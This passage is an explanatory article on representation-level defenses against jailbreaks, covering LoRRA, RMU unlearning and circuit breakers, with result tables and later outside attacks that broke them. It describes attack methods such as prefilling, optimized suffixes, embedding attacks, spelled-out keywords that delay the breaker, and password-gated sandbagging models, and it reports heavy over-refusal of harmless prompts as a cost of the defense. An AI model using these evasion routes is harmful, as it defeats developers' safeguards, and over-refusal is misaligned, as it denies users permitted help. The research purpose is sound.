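# From Representation Engineering to Circuit Breakers: LoRRA, Representation Rerouting and Cygnet

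## Controlling a language model through its representations, 2023 to early 2024

Circuit breakers are a defense against jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the defense, which trains a model so that its internal activations stop supporting a harmful answer once the model starts giving one. Most of the design came from two earlier methods, one for making models more honest and one for making them forget dangerous knowledge. Both methods had documented strengths and limits.

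A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of activations for every token from the previous layer's vectors, and this vector is the token's representation at that layer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token, so everything the model writes depends on these representations.

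Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them on human judgments of safe and unsafe answers until a refusal becomes the likely reply. This refusal training supervises the model's output text. Some jailbreaks get around it by simply telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". Others append a string of apparent nonsense found by a search algorithm. Zou and colleagues argue in the circuit-breaker paper that refusal training adds refusal states to a model without removing the harmful ones, so nothing else stops an attack that gets past the refusal.

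Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. With a LoRA adapter, the developer instead freezes a weight matrix $W$, adds the product of two thin matrices to make $W + BA$, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, so the model runs as fast as before.

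### Reading a concept and changing it

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) gave a name and a set of baseline methods to work that several groups had already begun. Representation engineering, or RepE, takes representations as its unit of study. The paper contrasts it with mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network from the bottom up through neurons and the circuits that connect them. (The later name "circuit breaker" does not refer to these circuits.) *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, describes the field as a pipeline that identifies how a model represents a concept, then uses that knowledge to steer the representation on new inputs.

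To measure honesty in a model, Zou and colleagues ran each of a set of true statements through it twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They recorded the representations of the statement's tokens both times and subtracted one from the other. The statement is the same in both runs, so the difference mostly reflects the instruction. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce the differences to a single direction, the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. The dot product of the reading vector with a new representation gives an honesty score, which separated honest from dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples.

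A direction that predicts a concept may not control it, so control has to be tested separately. The same researchers compared several ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a scenario is. Logistic regression, a supervised classifier, produced the direction with the highest accuracy, but pushing activations along it hardly changed the model's text.

The simplest control method adds the reading vector to the activations while the model runs, or subtracts it, but it uses the same vector for every input. A contrast vector depends on the input. The model processes the same text under two opposed prompts, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference between the two representations becomes the vector to add. This method is much stronger but takes more compute, because every input needs extra passes through the model. A change at an early layer also affects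 all the later ones, so the contrast vector must be recomputed layer by layer. Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves this extra computation into training, where LoRA adapters learn to produce the shift without a special prompt.

### How LoRRA works

LoRRA uses two copies of a model, a frozen one and one that has LoRA adapters on its attention weights, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. The training data for the honesty experiments were instructions and answers unrelated to honesty, taken from the public dataset Alpaca.

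For each instruction and answer, the algorithm builds three inputs: a plain version $x$, a version $x^+$ with the truthful prompt and a version $x^-$ with the untruthful prompt. The frozen model $M$ processes all three. Writing $R(M, l, x)$ for its representation of $x$ at layer $l$, the contrast vector is

$$v_l^c = R(M, l, x^+) - R(M, l, x^-)$$

and the target representation is

$$r_l^t = R(M, l, x) + \alpha v_l^c + \beta v_l^r$$

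where $v_l^r$ is an optional reading vector and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each push. The copy with adapters then processes only the plain version, which gives its own representation $r_l^p$. The loss is the distance $\lVert m(r_l^p - r_l^t) \rVert_2$, summed over the chosen layers. The mask $m$ blanks out every position before the answer, so only response tokens count. Training adjusts the adapters to shrink this distance, and at no point does the loss compare the model's words with any desired words.

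Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the frozen model represents an answer token as (2, 1) with no added prompt, as (2, 2) under the truthful prompt and as (2, 0) under the untruthful one. The contrast vector is (0, 2). With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, the target is (2, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (2, 2). The adapters have no effect at first, so the adapted model starts at (2, 1) and the loss starts at 1. Training lowers the loss by raising the second coordinate. The first coordinate should stay at 2 because it is the same under both prompts.

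For honesty, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 0. In the toy case that would put the target at (2, 11), far past the point that the truthful prompt reaches by itself. They trained rank-8 adapters for only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, and tested the result on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In its MC1 format, a model gets a question right if it gives the one true option a higher probability than any other. The scores for Llama-2-Chat, in percent, were:

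| Model size | No control | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 34.1 | 47.9 | 42.3 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 47.5 |

LoRRA kept about two thirds of the contrast vector's gain with almost no extra compute at inference, whereas the contrast vector more than tripled inference compute. Directly prompting the model to be more truthful did not help, which suggests that the gain came from exaggerating the difference between the two prompts.

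A reading vector for truthfulness picked the right option for the 7B model 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 31% using the model's output probabilities. Representation Engineering concludes that the model is often knowingly dishonest. That conclusion goes further than the results support, since they show only a gap between two ways of scoring a multiple-choice test. The gain from LoRRA is real however one interprets the gap.

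The effect was smaller on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games that tracks immoral and power-seeking acts. LoRRA lowered the 7B model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its game reward barely changed (19.5 to 19.4).

### Harmful requests

The 2023 paper also studied jailbreaks, using reading vectors rather than LoRRA. From 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, Zou and colleagues extracted a reading vector for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The vector separated held-out harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. They then added jailbreaks to the instructions, using the "Sure, here's" trick and a nonsense suffix from GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for such strings. With the suffix, Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful instructions, but the reading vector's accuracy stayed above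 90%.

So the jailbroken model still represented the request as harmful, even though it answered it. This makes a defense inside the model seem promising, since a mechanism that acts on harmfulness would not have to detect each new attack. The finding applies only partly to circuit breakers, because the 2023 experiment measured the model's representation of the request's harmfulness, while circuit breakers act on representations of the harmful answer.

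To turn detection into resistance, the researchers could not simply add the harmfulness vector $v$ everywhere, or the model would lean toward refusing everything. They used a conditional rule,

$$R' = R + \mathrm{sign}(R^\top v)\, v$$

which adds the vector where the representation already points toward harmfulness and subtracts it where the representation points away. On 500 new instructions, half of them harmful, refusals of the harmful half rose from 65% to 84% under the manual jailbreak and from 16% to 83% under the GCG attack. Ordinary use paid for some of this. With no attack at all, the share of harmless instructions that the model followed fell from 94% to 88%.

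Those gains are large, but the test was fairly easy because the attack strings were universal rather than specific to Vicuna. An attacker who searched for a new suffix against the controlled model would be harder to stop. The same tools can also weaken a model's refusals. Adding a happiness vector to Llama-2-Chat-13B raised its compliance with harmful instructions from 0% to 100%. In 2025, Wehner and colleagues still listed reliability and robustness on unfamiliar inputs among the things that RepE had to improve before it would be usable in practice.

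### RMU: disrupting one thing and protecting the rest

LoRRA's loss has a single term, which pulls every training example toward a meaningful target. It has no term that preserves other behavior. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which Zou again co-authored, introduced such a term in March 2024. The paper presented a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, along with a method for removing such knowledge from a model.

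Li and colleagues first released the method under the name CUT. It steered the model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Further experiments showed that the direction did not matter. The method worked because it made the activations large, and later layers have trouble processing very large activations from earlier ones. They therefore replaced the novice direction with a random one, which did not reduce performance, and renamed the method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU.

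RMU fine-tunes a model on two datasets with two losses. For a hazardous text of $L_f$ tokens, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{L_f} \sum_t \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c \cdot \mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2$$

averaged over the forget set, where $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the trained model's representation of token $t$ at one chosen layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets how far out the target lies. For a harmless text of $L_r$ tokens, the retain loss is

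$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{L_r} \sum_t \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2^2$$

which penalizes any drift from the original model. The total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ now weighs protection against disruption and has no relation to LoRRA's $\alpha$.

If the point (2, 1) from the earlier example belongs to a hazardous token, and $\mathbf{u}$ is (0.6, 0.8) with $c = 10$, its target is (6, 8) and its forget loss starts at 16 + 49 = 65. If it belongs to a harmless token, its target is its original position, (2, 1), so its loss is 0 until training on the hazardous text moves it.

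Unlike LoRRA, which moves a representation toward a better version of itself, RMU moves it toward a target with no meaning, because it only has to make the representation useless. The second loss limits the damage to the knowledge being removed. RMU also uses no adapters and updates weights directly in three neighboring layers. The forget sets were biology papers and passages about hacking from GitHub, and the retain set was text from Wikipedia.

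The current version of the paper gives the following accuracies, in percent, before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

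The overall MMLU score does not reveal some of the collateral damage. Zephyr's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions, which is about chance level, and from 65% to 45% on its computer security questions. Wikipedia text evidently does not protect harmless knowledge that is closely related to the hazardous knowledge.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge could be recovered after RMU. They ran GCG against Yi-34B on two prompts. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 search steps, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Two prompts are very few, but the attack did target the defended model itself. Fine-tuning was more effective. When the researchers applied RMU to Mistral-7B and then trained it further on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on the hacking questions recovered. They concede that RMU, which changes only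 three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. They also exclude later fine-tuning from the threats they try to counter, arguing that a provider who keeps the weights private can apply unlearning last, just before serving the model. For models with public weights, they hold that unlearning hinders misuse of the model as released but does not stop an attacker from training the knowledge back in.

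RMU is also sensitive to the choice of model and settings. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, ran it on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave each a single score for both forgetting WMDP and keeping MMLU. Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.28 to 0.40, while those of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3 changed by at most 0.01. Poor settings may explain some of this, since they found that the best weight on the retain loss varied substantially between models and datasets. The constant $c$ is just as hard to set. Li's team used 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the two larger models. In the circuit-breaker paper, Zou and colleagues called the need to tune $c$ a drawback. Their main technique, Representation Rerouting, kept RMU's pair of losses but dropped the random vector.

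## How Representation Rerouting works, June 2024

A user can ask a chatbot for bomb-making instructions in endless ways: in Zulu, inside a story, or with a string of nonsense found by a search algorithm. The instructions that come back vary much less, and Zou and colleagues built Representation Rerouting (RR) on that difference. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse known attacks, often fails against attacks it did not include, and a filter on requests has to recognize each new form of a request. RR changes the representations from which the model writes the harmful answer, so a developer has to cover the harmful outputs, which the paper calls "a well defined set", but does not need to list the inputs that lead to them.

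The argument also relies on language models writing one token at a time. To get a full set of instructions, an attacker has to keep the model producing them until the end, and each token gives the defense another chance to interrupt.

Zou and colleagues call the approach "attack-agnostic" because, they argue, the representation behind a harmful output is independent of the attack that elicited it. Strictly, this is false, because a model computes each token's representation from all the tokens before it, including the attack. But RR only requires harmful answers to have similar enough representations across attacks that training on some of them carries over to the rest. Only experiments can show whether they do. The claim is also limited to content that a model should never produce, and the paper tests only single-turn conversations. RR would not stop someone from fooling an image classifier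 into choosing the wrong label, because no label is harmful in itself.

The paper's preprint often calls the process "short-circuiting". The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, replaced nearly every instance with "circuit breaking".

### What changed from LoRRA

RR keeps LoRRA's frozen model, LoRA adapters and loss on representations. LoRRA's loss gives each representation a point to move to, whereas RR's only specifies a direction to move away from. Like RMU, RR trains on two datasets. Training should change the model's representations of the circuit breaker set, which contains harmful text, and preserve its representations of the retain set.

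Two smaller changes broaden the intervention. RR puts adapters on every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20, not just on attention weights. For robustness, Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss to both the user's text and the assistant's.

### The two losses

For a token of harmful text, let $r_{\text{orig}}$ be the frozen model's representation and $r_{\text{cb}}$ the adapted model's. The rerouting loss is

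$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{r_{\text{orig}} \cdot r_{\text{cb}}}{\lVert r_{\text{orig}} \rVert_2 \, \lVert r_{\text{cb}} \rVert_2}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

Suppose the frozen model represents a token of a harmful answer as (3, 4). The adapted model starts at the same point, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training moves the vector to (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25 and the loss falls to 0.6. At (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the loss is 0. The vector (−3, −4) has a cosine of −1, but the ReLU makes its loss 0 too. Without the ReLU, training would keep pushing the vector toward (−3, −4), which is as specific a target as the original. The vector's length doesn't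 affect the loss, so (30, 40), which is ten times as long as (3, 4), still has a loss of 1.

In two dimensions, only one line through the origin is perpendicular to (3, 4). Llama-3-8B's representations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors with that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Almost any thorough scrambling of a harmful representation therefore brings the loss close to zero, so the developer does not have to choose a target direction.

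For retained text the loss is the same as RMU's, except that it does not square the distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert r_{\text{orig}} - r_{\text{cb}} \rVert_2$$

If (3, 4) belonged to a harmless token, the loss would be zero for leaving it unchanged and √50, or about 7.1, for moving it to (4, −3).

RMU requires choosing how far out to put a random target. The cosine loss avoids this problem because it has no target. AdapRMU, another solution from 2024, keeps the random direction and, according to Atil and colleagues, adjusts the scaling constant to the size of the representations it has to disrupt. Zou and colleagues tried their own random-vector loss, which also removes the constant by scaling both vectors to length 1. They left other targets to future work, including a direction associated with refusal and the embedding of the token that ends a response.

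### Schedule and cost

Training minimizes $c_s \mathcal{L}_s + c_r \mathcal{L}_r$, and the two weights change over the $T$ training steps:

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha \frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\alpha$ is 10 and $T$ is 150. The rerouting and retain weights are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. Training therefore disrupts the harmful representations first and repairs collateral damage later. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, the other main test model, $\alpha$ is 5. A preprint version swaps the two formulas, but this looks like a misprint because its appendix describes a rerouting weight that starts large and shrinks, as in the NeurIPS version.

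The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so the last eleven keep their original weights but receive different input. Each training run used batches of 16 examples and took 20 minutes on a single A100, a data-center GPU.

Zou and colleagues chose these settings using prewritten attacks from the validation set of HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests and automated attacks. The paper calls its test attacks "unseen" because RR never trains on attacks, but the researchers did see some attack results while tuning the method.

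### Harmful answers without the requests

To build the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues gave an uncensored language model some examples and a wide range of categories, and had it write short harmful requests with harmful answers. They then discarded every generated example that scored above 0.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording, against any of HarmBench's standard requests. This filter removes near copies but can miss requests on the same subject in different words, so the test requests are closer to the training data than the attacks are.

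Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most plain harmful requests, so its representations when processing such a request may be those of a model about to refuse. Rerouting them would damage the refusal and leave the harmful states unchanged. The researchers therefore deleted the request from harmful examples and kept only the answer. With no request to refuse, the model processes the answer much as it would after a successful jailbreak.

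The retain set contains ordinary instructional conversations from the UltraChat dataset and examples from XSTest, a collection for detecting exaggerated refusals. For Llama-3, it also contains refusals of harmful requests. The trained model is meant to still refuse politely when someone asks outright for something harmful, and to break down only if an attack gets past the refusal.

The same losses work with other kinds of data. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that accepts images, the researchers generated descriptions of photographs and had an uncensored model write harmful questions and answers about them. They froze the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into vectors, and applied the rerouting loss to all tokens after the image. For AI agents, which act by calling software functions, they took harmless function definitions from a public dataset, had a language model write harmful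 requests for them, and used GPT-3.5-turbo to carry out the requests. They added the resulting function calls to the circuit breaker set and used the original dataset as the retain set.

### Which parts matter

Zou and colleagues removed or replaced parts of RR and measured each variant's attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. They averaged it over six attack settings, one of which was the plain request with no attack added. They used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations on a scale of 1 to 10, to measure how much the defense reduced the model's ability.

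| Model | Variant | Average ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | RR | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3 | No refusal-bypassing examples in the circuit breaker set | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3 | No refusals in the retain set | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3 | New random positive vector at each step as target | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3 | RMU's loss | Did not converge | – |
| Mistral | RR | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral | New random positive vector at each step as target | 6.1 | 7.4 |
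| Mistral | RMU's loss | 2.8 | 7.1 |

For Llama-3, training on examples that bypass refusal cut the attack success rate (ASR) by more than half with almost no downside. Including refusals in the retain set made the model somewhat easier to attack, but the researchers accepted this because it improved conversation.

The evidence for the cosine loss is more mixed. On Llama-3 it clearly beat the alternatives. RMU's loss failed to converge, as did a version with random vectors centered on zero. A badly chosen scaling constant could explain RMU's failure. On Mistral, however, RMU's loss converged and let through fewer than half as many attacks as RR, but lost 0.4 points on MT-Bench. RR preserved nearly all of Mistral's undefended score of 7.6. Which is better depends on how much ability a developer will give up. The paper reports no error bars, so the small gap between RR and the random positive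 vectors on Mistral means little.

Another experiment bears directly on the claim that harmful outputs form a set that a developer can cover. The researchers split the circuit breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. For Llama-3, the average ASRs in percent were:

| Trained on | General harm | Misinformation | Illegal activities | Harassment | Cybercrime | Chemical and biological |
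|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9 | 15.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 20.6 |
| Misinformation | 23.1 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 20.3 | 41.3 |
| Illegal activities | 15.3 | 25.5 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 15.1 | 33.9 |
| Harassment | 20.8 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 43.2 |
| Cybercrime | 47.2 | 80.1 | 28.0 | 36.3 | 4.4 | 51.2 |
| Chemical and biological | 32.9 | 73.3 | 36.0 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 1.6 |

A model trained only on cybercrime blocked nearly all cybercrime requests but answered 80.1% of misinformation requests. Training on general harm carried over to other categories much better, though that model still answered a fifth of the chemical and biological requests. Developers using RR don't have to anticipate attacks, but they do have to anticipate which harms to train against, because the model can still answer requests for harms they leave out.

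The choice of training category mattered less for Mistral. The version trained on general harm had an attack success rate of at most 4.2% in every category. Mistral's highest rate was 41.4%, when the version trained on the chemical and biological category was tested on illegal activities.

### What happens inside the model

To observe circuit breaking in progress, the researchers used prefilling, which means they supplied the opening words of a harmful answer as if the model had written them. One opening introduced instructions for making methamphetamine and broke off partway into the first step. They ran the same words through Llama-3 with and without circuit breakers and compared the representations token by token at layers 5, 10 and 20.

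At layer 5 the two models barely differed, as expected, since the loss acts only on layers 10 and 20. At those two layers the cosine similarity dropped sharply partway through the prefilled words, before the model had written anything. Mistral reacted the same way, and when it started writing, it repeated word fragments such as "ain" and "ista".

The vectors also grew much longer, although the rerouting loss does not reward length. RR may therefore disrupt a model partly in the same way as RMU. However, with a prefilled answer about bombs, the vectors grew clearly at layer 20 but not much at layer 10.

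When the researchers spelled the drug's name "m-e-t-h", Mistral's representations did not break during the prefilled text. The cosines fell only slightly, and the later layers' vectors grew only after the model had begun to write. Zou and colleagues say that a model under attack commonly starts on harmful content, then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful. The delay is a small example of how the representation of a harmful answer depends partly on its wording. The published plots cover only three prompts, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how often it acts too late.

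A user who triggers the circuit breaker therefore gets gibberish, which is less clear than a refusal. The researchers suggest that a provider could detect from the representations that the circuit breaker has been triggered, stop the output and display an explanation.

### Reading instead of rerouting

Zou and colleagues also tested detecting harmful representations instead of changing them. They used harmfulness probes, small classifiers that monitor a model's activations without changing its weights. They trained the probes on the same circuit breaker and retain sets, using activations from layer 16 of Mistral and the final layer of Llama-3. One probe was linear, and the other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. If a probe flagged any token of an answer, the system stopped and printed a refusal.

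A probe can block every attack if it flags everything, so the comparison had to hold over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, roughly constant. The researchers used 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and set each probe's threshold so that it refused about as many of them as RR did. On Llama-3 that was 6.2%, up from 2.2% for the original model. The ASRs for Llama-3, in percent, were:

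| Attack | No added defense | Linear probe | MLP probe | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 12.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T (jailbreaks from an automated pipeline) | 17.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| GCG (nonsense suffix) | 44.5 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Input embedding | 80.4 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Average | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

The input embedding attack directly optimizes the vectors that enter the model. It doesn't have to find real words, so it is stronger than anything a user could type into a chat window.

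RR did best in every row here. On Mistral the averages were closer, at 19.0% for the linear probe, 14.3% for the MLP probe and 11.2% for RR, and the MLP probe beat RR on handwritten jailbreaks and the embedding attack. The test favored the probes in one respect, because the attackers did not know about them or optimize against them. Even so, a classifier this small stopped about four fifths of the successful attacks on both models. Zou and colleagues attribute much of that to checking every token of the answer, which a one-time filter on the request cannot do. They add that a provider can use probes and RR together.

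The choice between a probe and RR depends partly on who runs the model. A probe only works if the provider watches the activations and can cut off the output. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without the probe, but RR's changes are in the weights.

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers have since turned probes from diagnostic tools into active safety monitors that often detect problems earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. Probes are more efficient because they reuse features the model has already computed, so a second language model does not have to process the whole output. Newer designs go beyond linear classifiers and use attention or running averages.

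### Does RR remove the ability to do harm?

The method's design makes it doubtful that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, which Zou and colleagues describe as removing "intrinsic model hazards". The adapters sit on top of frozen weights, so subtracting them restores the original model exactly, and the harmful knowledge must still be in those weights. The rerouting loss also rewards only a change of direction at two layers, which a model can achieve without losing any information. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in models that hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, RR left the skill gated and did not erase it.

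## Robustness claims and outside tests, 2024 to 2026

If the harmful knowledge stays in the weights, RR works only if it keeps attackers from reaching that knowledge. Zou and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using plain harmful requests from HarmBench and nine kinds of attack. They used a classifier to judge the answers and checked its results by hand. For comparison, they included R2D2, a Mistral model trained to withstand GCG.

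Among the attacks not yet described, PAIR has a second language model rewrite a jailbreak after seeing how the target responds, and AutoDAN is another automated prompt generator. The RepE attack shifts the model's activations away from refusal. The ASRs, in percent, were:

| Test | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral + RR | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
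| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation (six languages) | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embedding | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| RepE | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
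| **Average** | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

Representation Rerouting lowered the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3, while MT-Bench scores barely changed. Across six other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, the average stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3. The largest loss was about two points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages.

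R2D2 did better than RR against GCG, the attack it was trained on, and against translated requests. But it let through most TAP-T and PAIR attacks, and its MT-Bench score was much lower. R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap in ability.

PAIR was the most successful attack against both RR models among those an ordinary chat user could run. It uses the model's replies to refine its prompts, which mattered in later tests.

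### Images and function calls

For the image test, Zou and colleagues paired 133 harmful requests with pictures and used the model's gradients to alter the pictures so that the model would tend to comply. This attack got harmful answers from the original LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B 91.0% of the time and from the RR version 14.3% of the time. A prompt telling the original model to refuse unsafe questions kept the rate to 12.0% with unaltered pictures but gave no protection under attack, when the rate was 96.2%. Against the RR version, 22.9% of attacks for illegal activities succeeded, but none for malware or hate speech did. The RR version scored within half a point of the original on two tests of image understanding.

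The researchers wrote their own test for AI agents, with 100 requests for harmful actions such as sending a fraudulent email. RR cut Llama-3's compliance from 58% to 8% when the user simply asked. In a harder version, the user forced the model to begin its answer with a function's name, an option that major providers offer to developers. RR cut compliance in this version from 82% to 14%, while a safety prompt cut it only to 78%. The RR model's score on a standard function-calling benchmark rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

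### What "unseen" meant

The attacks in these tests were "unseen" only in that RR training had not included them. Every text test was a single-turn conversation, and none involved an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against RR in particular.

Some of the attacks, including GCG and the embedding attack, searched for weaknesses in the defended model. These two optimize for a compliant opening, because a refusal-trained model that has begun to comply usually continues. RR is meant to interrupt the answer after that point, so an attack can get the opening it optimized for and still get gibberish after it. This leaves open how RR would fare against an attack with a better-suited objective.

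### Attacks on the released models

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (July 2024), Schwinn and Geisler reran the embedding attack on both RR models. They doubted the original ASRs of 9.6% and 15.7% because, in other fields, an attacker who can change a model's input vectors without limit should always succeed. Such low rates could mean that the attack was weak.

After the researchers improved the optimization, the attack success rate rose to 51.7% on Llama-3 and 57.2% on Mistral. It reached 100% on both models when they also checked several answers for each request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was a success. They manually checked samples of the classifier's verdicts and concluded that the classifier had probably not inflated the result.

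Schwinn and Geisler call this attack unrealistic for closed models and relevant mainly to open ones. It also reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, including Llama-2-7B-Chat. They recommend it as a sanity check on evaluations, and by that standard the embedding row in the 2024 results does not measure robustness.

Thompson and Sklar of Confirm Labs tested the Llama-3 model within days of its release. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), they say that the attacks in the original paper try to force a standard agreeable opening, which is true of the optimized attacks but not of the translations or the handwritten jailbreaks. They found the model "moderately vulnerable" when they aimed instead for an opening that went straight into the content of the answer. Zou and colleagues had noted that openings tailored to a request can be more effective than the generic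 ones they used.

Confirm Labs had more success with an attack that uses the model's internal activations to guide the search for a prompt. The attack broke the model easily, even when the prompt also had to read as fluent text. The attacker needs the model's weights to find such a prompt, but the prompt itself is ordinary text.

One reader of the post objected that Confirm Labs had tried several openings on a single request and reported the one that worked, and that a developer could train against such openings too. One of the researchers replied that it was only the fourth opening they had tried. Another reader argued that even one failure is informative about a defense that is supposed to hold in the worst case. A single example proves that a weakness exists, but it can't show how common the weakness is or how much work an attacker would need to exploit it.

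### The cost to harmless requests

Confirm Labs also measured over-refusal, using prompts from *OR-Bench*, a benchmark of 80,000 automatically generated prompts that are harmless but tend to provoke refusals. RR raised Llama-3's refusal rate on the prompts tested from 4% to 38.5%.

Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller increase in refusals on ordinary WildChat requests, counting gibberish from the RR models as refusals. Llama-3's rate rose by four points, to 6.2%, and Mistral's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. R2D2 refused 10.6% of requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused 20.6%. The researchers concluded that RR models refuse considerably less than models with more refusal training.

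The two results are compatible. Confirm Labs ran its own check on 200 WildChat requests and got similar refusal rates: 5.5% for Llama-3, 9% for the RR version and 20% for Claude 3 Opus. Many of Claude's refusals had nothing to do with danger, such as declining to write stories about copyrighted characters. Most WildChat requests aren't close to a harmful subject, so they hardly test whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar. OR-Bench does test this. Claude refused only 9% of its requests, and RR did far worse than either Claude or the original Llama-3.

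One reader questioned whether these refusals were a flaw, since some of the benchmark's prompts sound suspicious and a developer may be happy to refuse them. But the RR model also refused a plea for help with Covid because it included the phrase "without breaking the law". A defense that refuses more of everything near a dangerous subject will stop more attacks without getting any better at recognizing harm, which may explain some of RR's measured robustness. Alarming words can't explain all of it, because the model also refused harmful requests that contained none.

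### Human attackers

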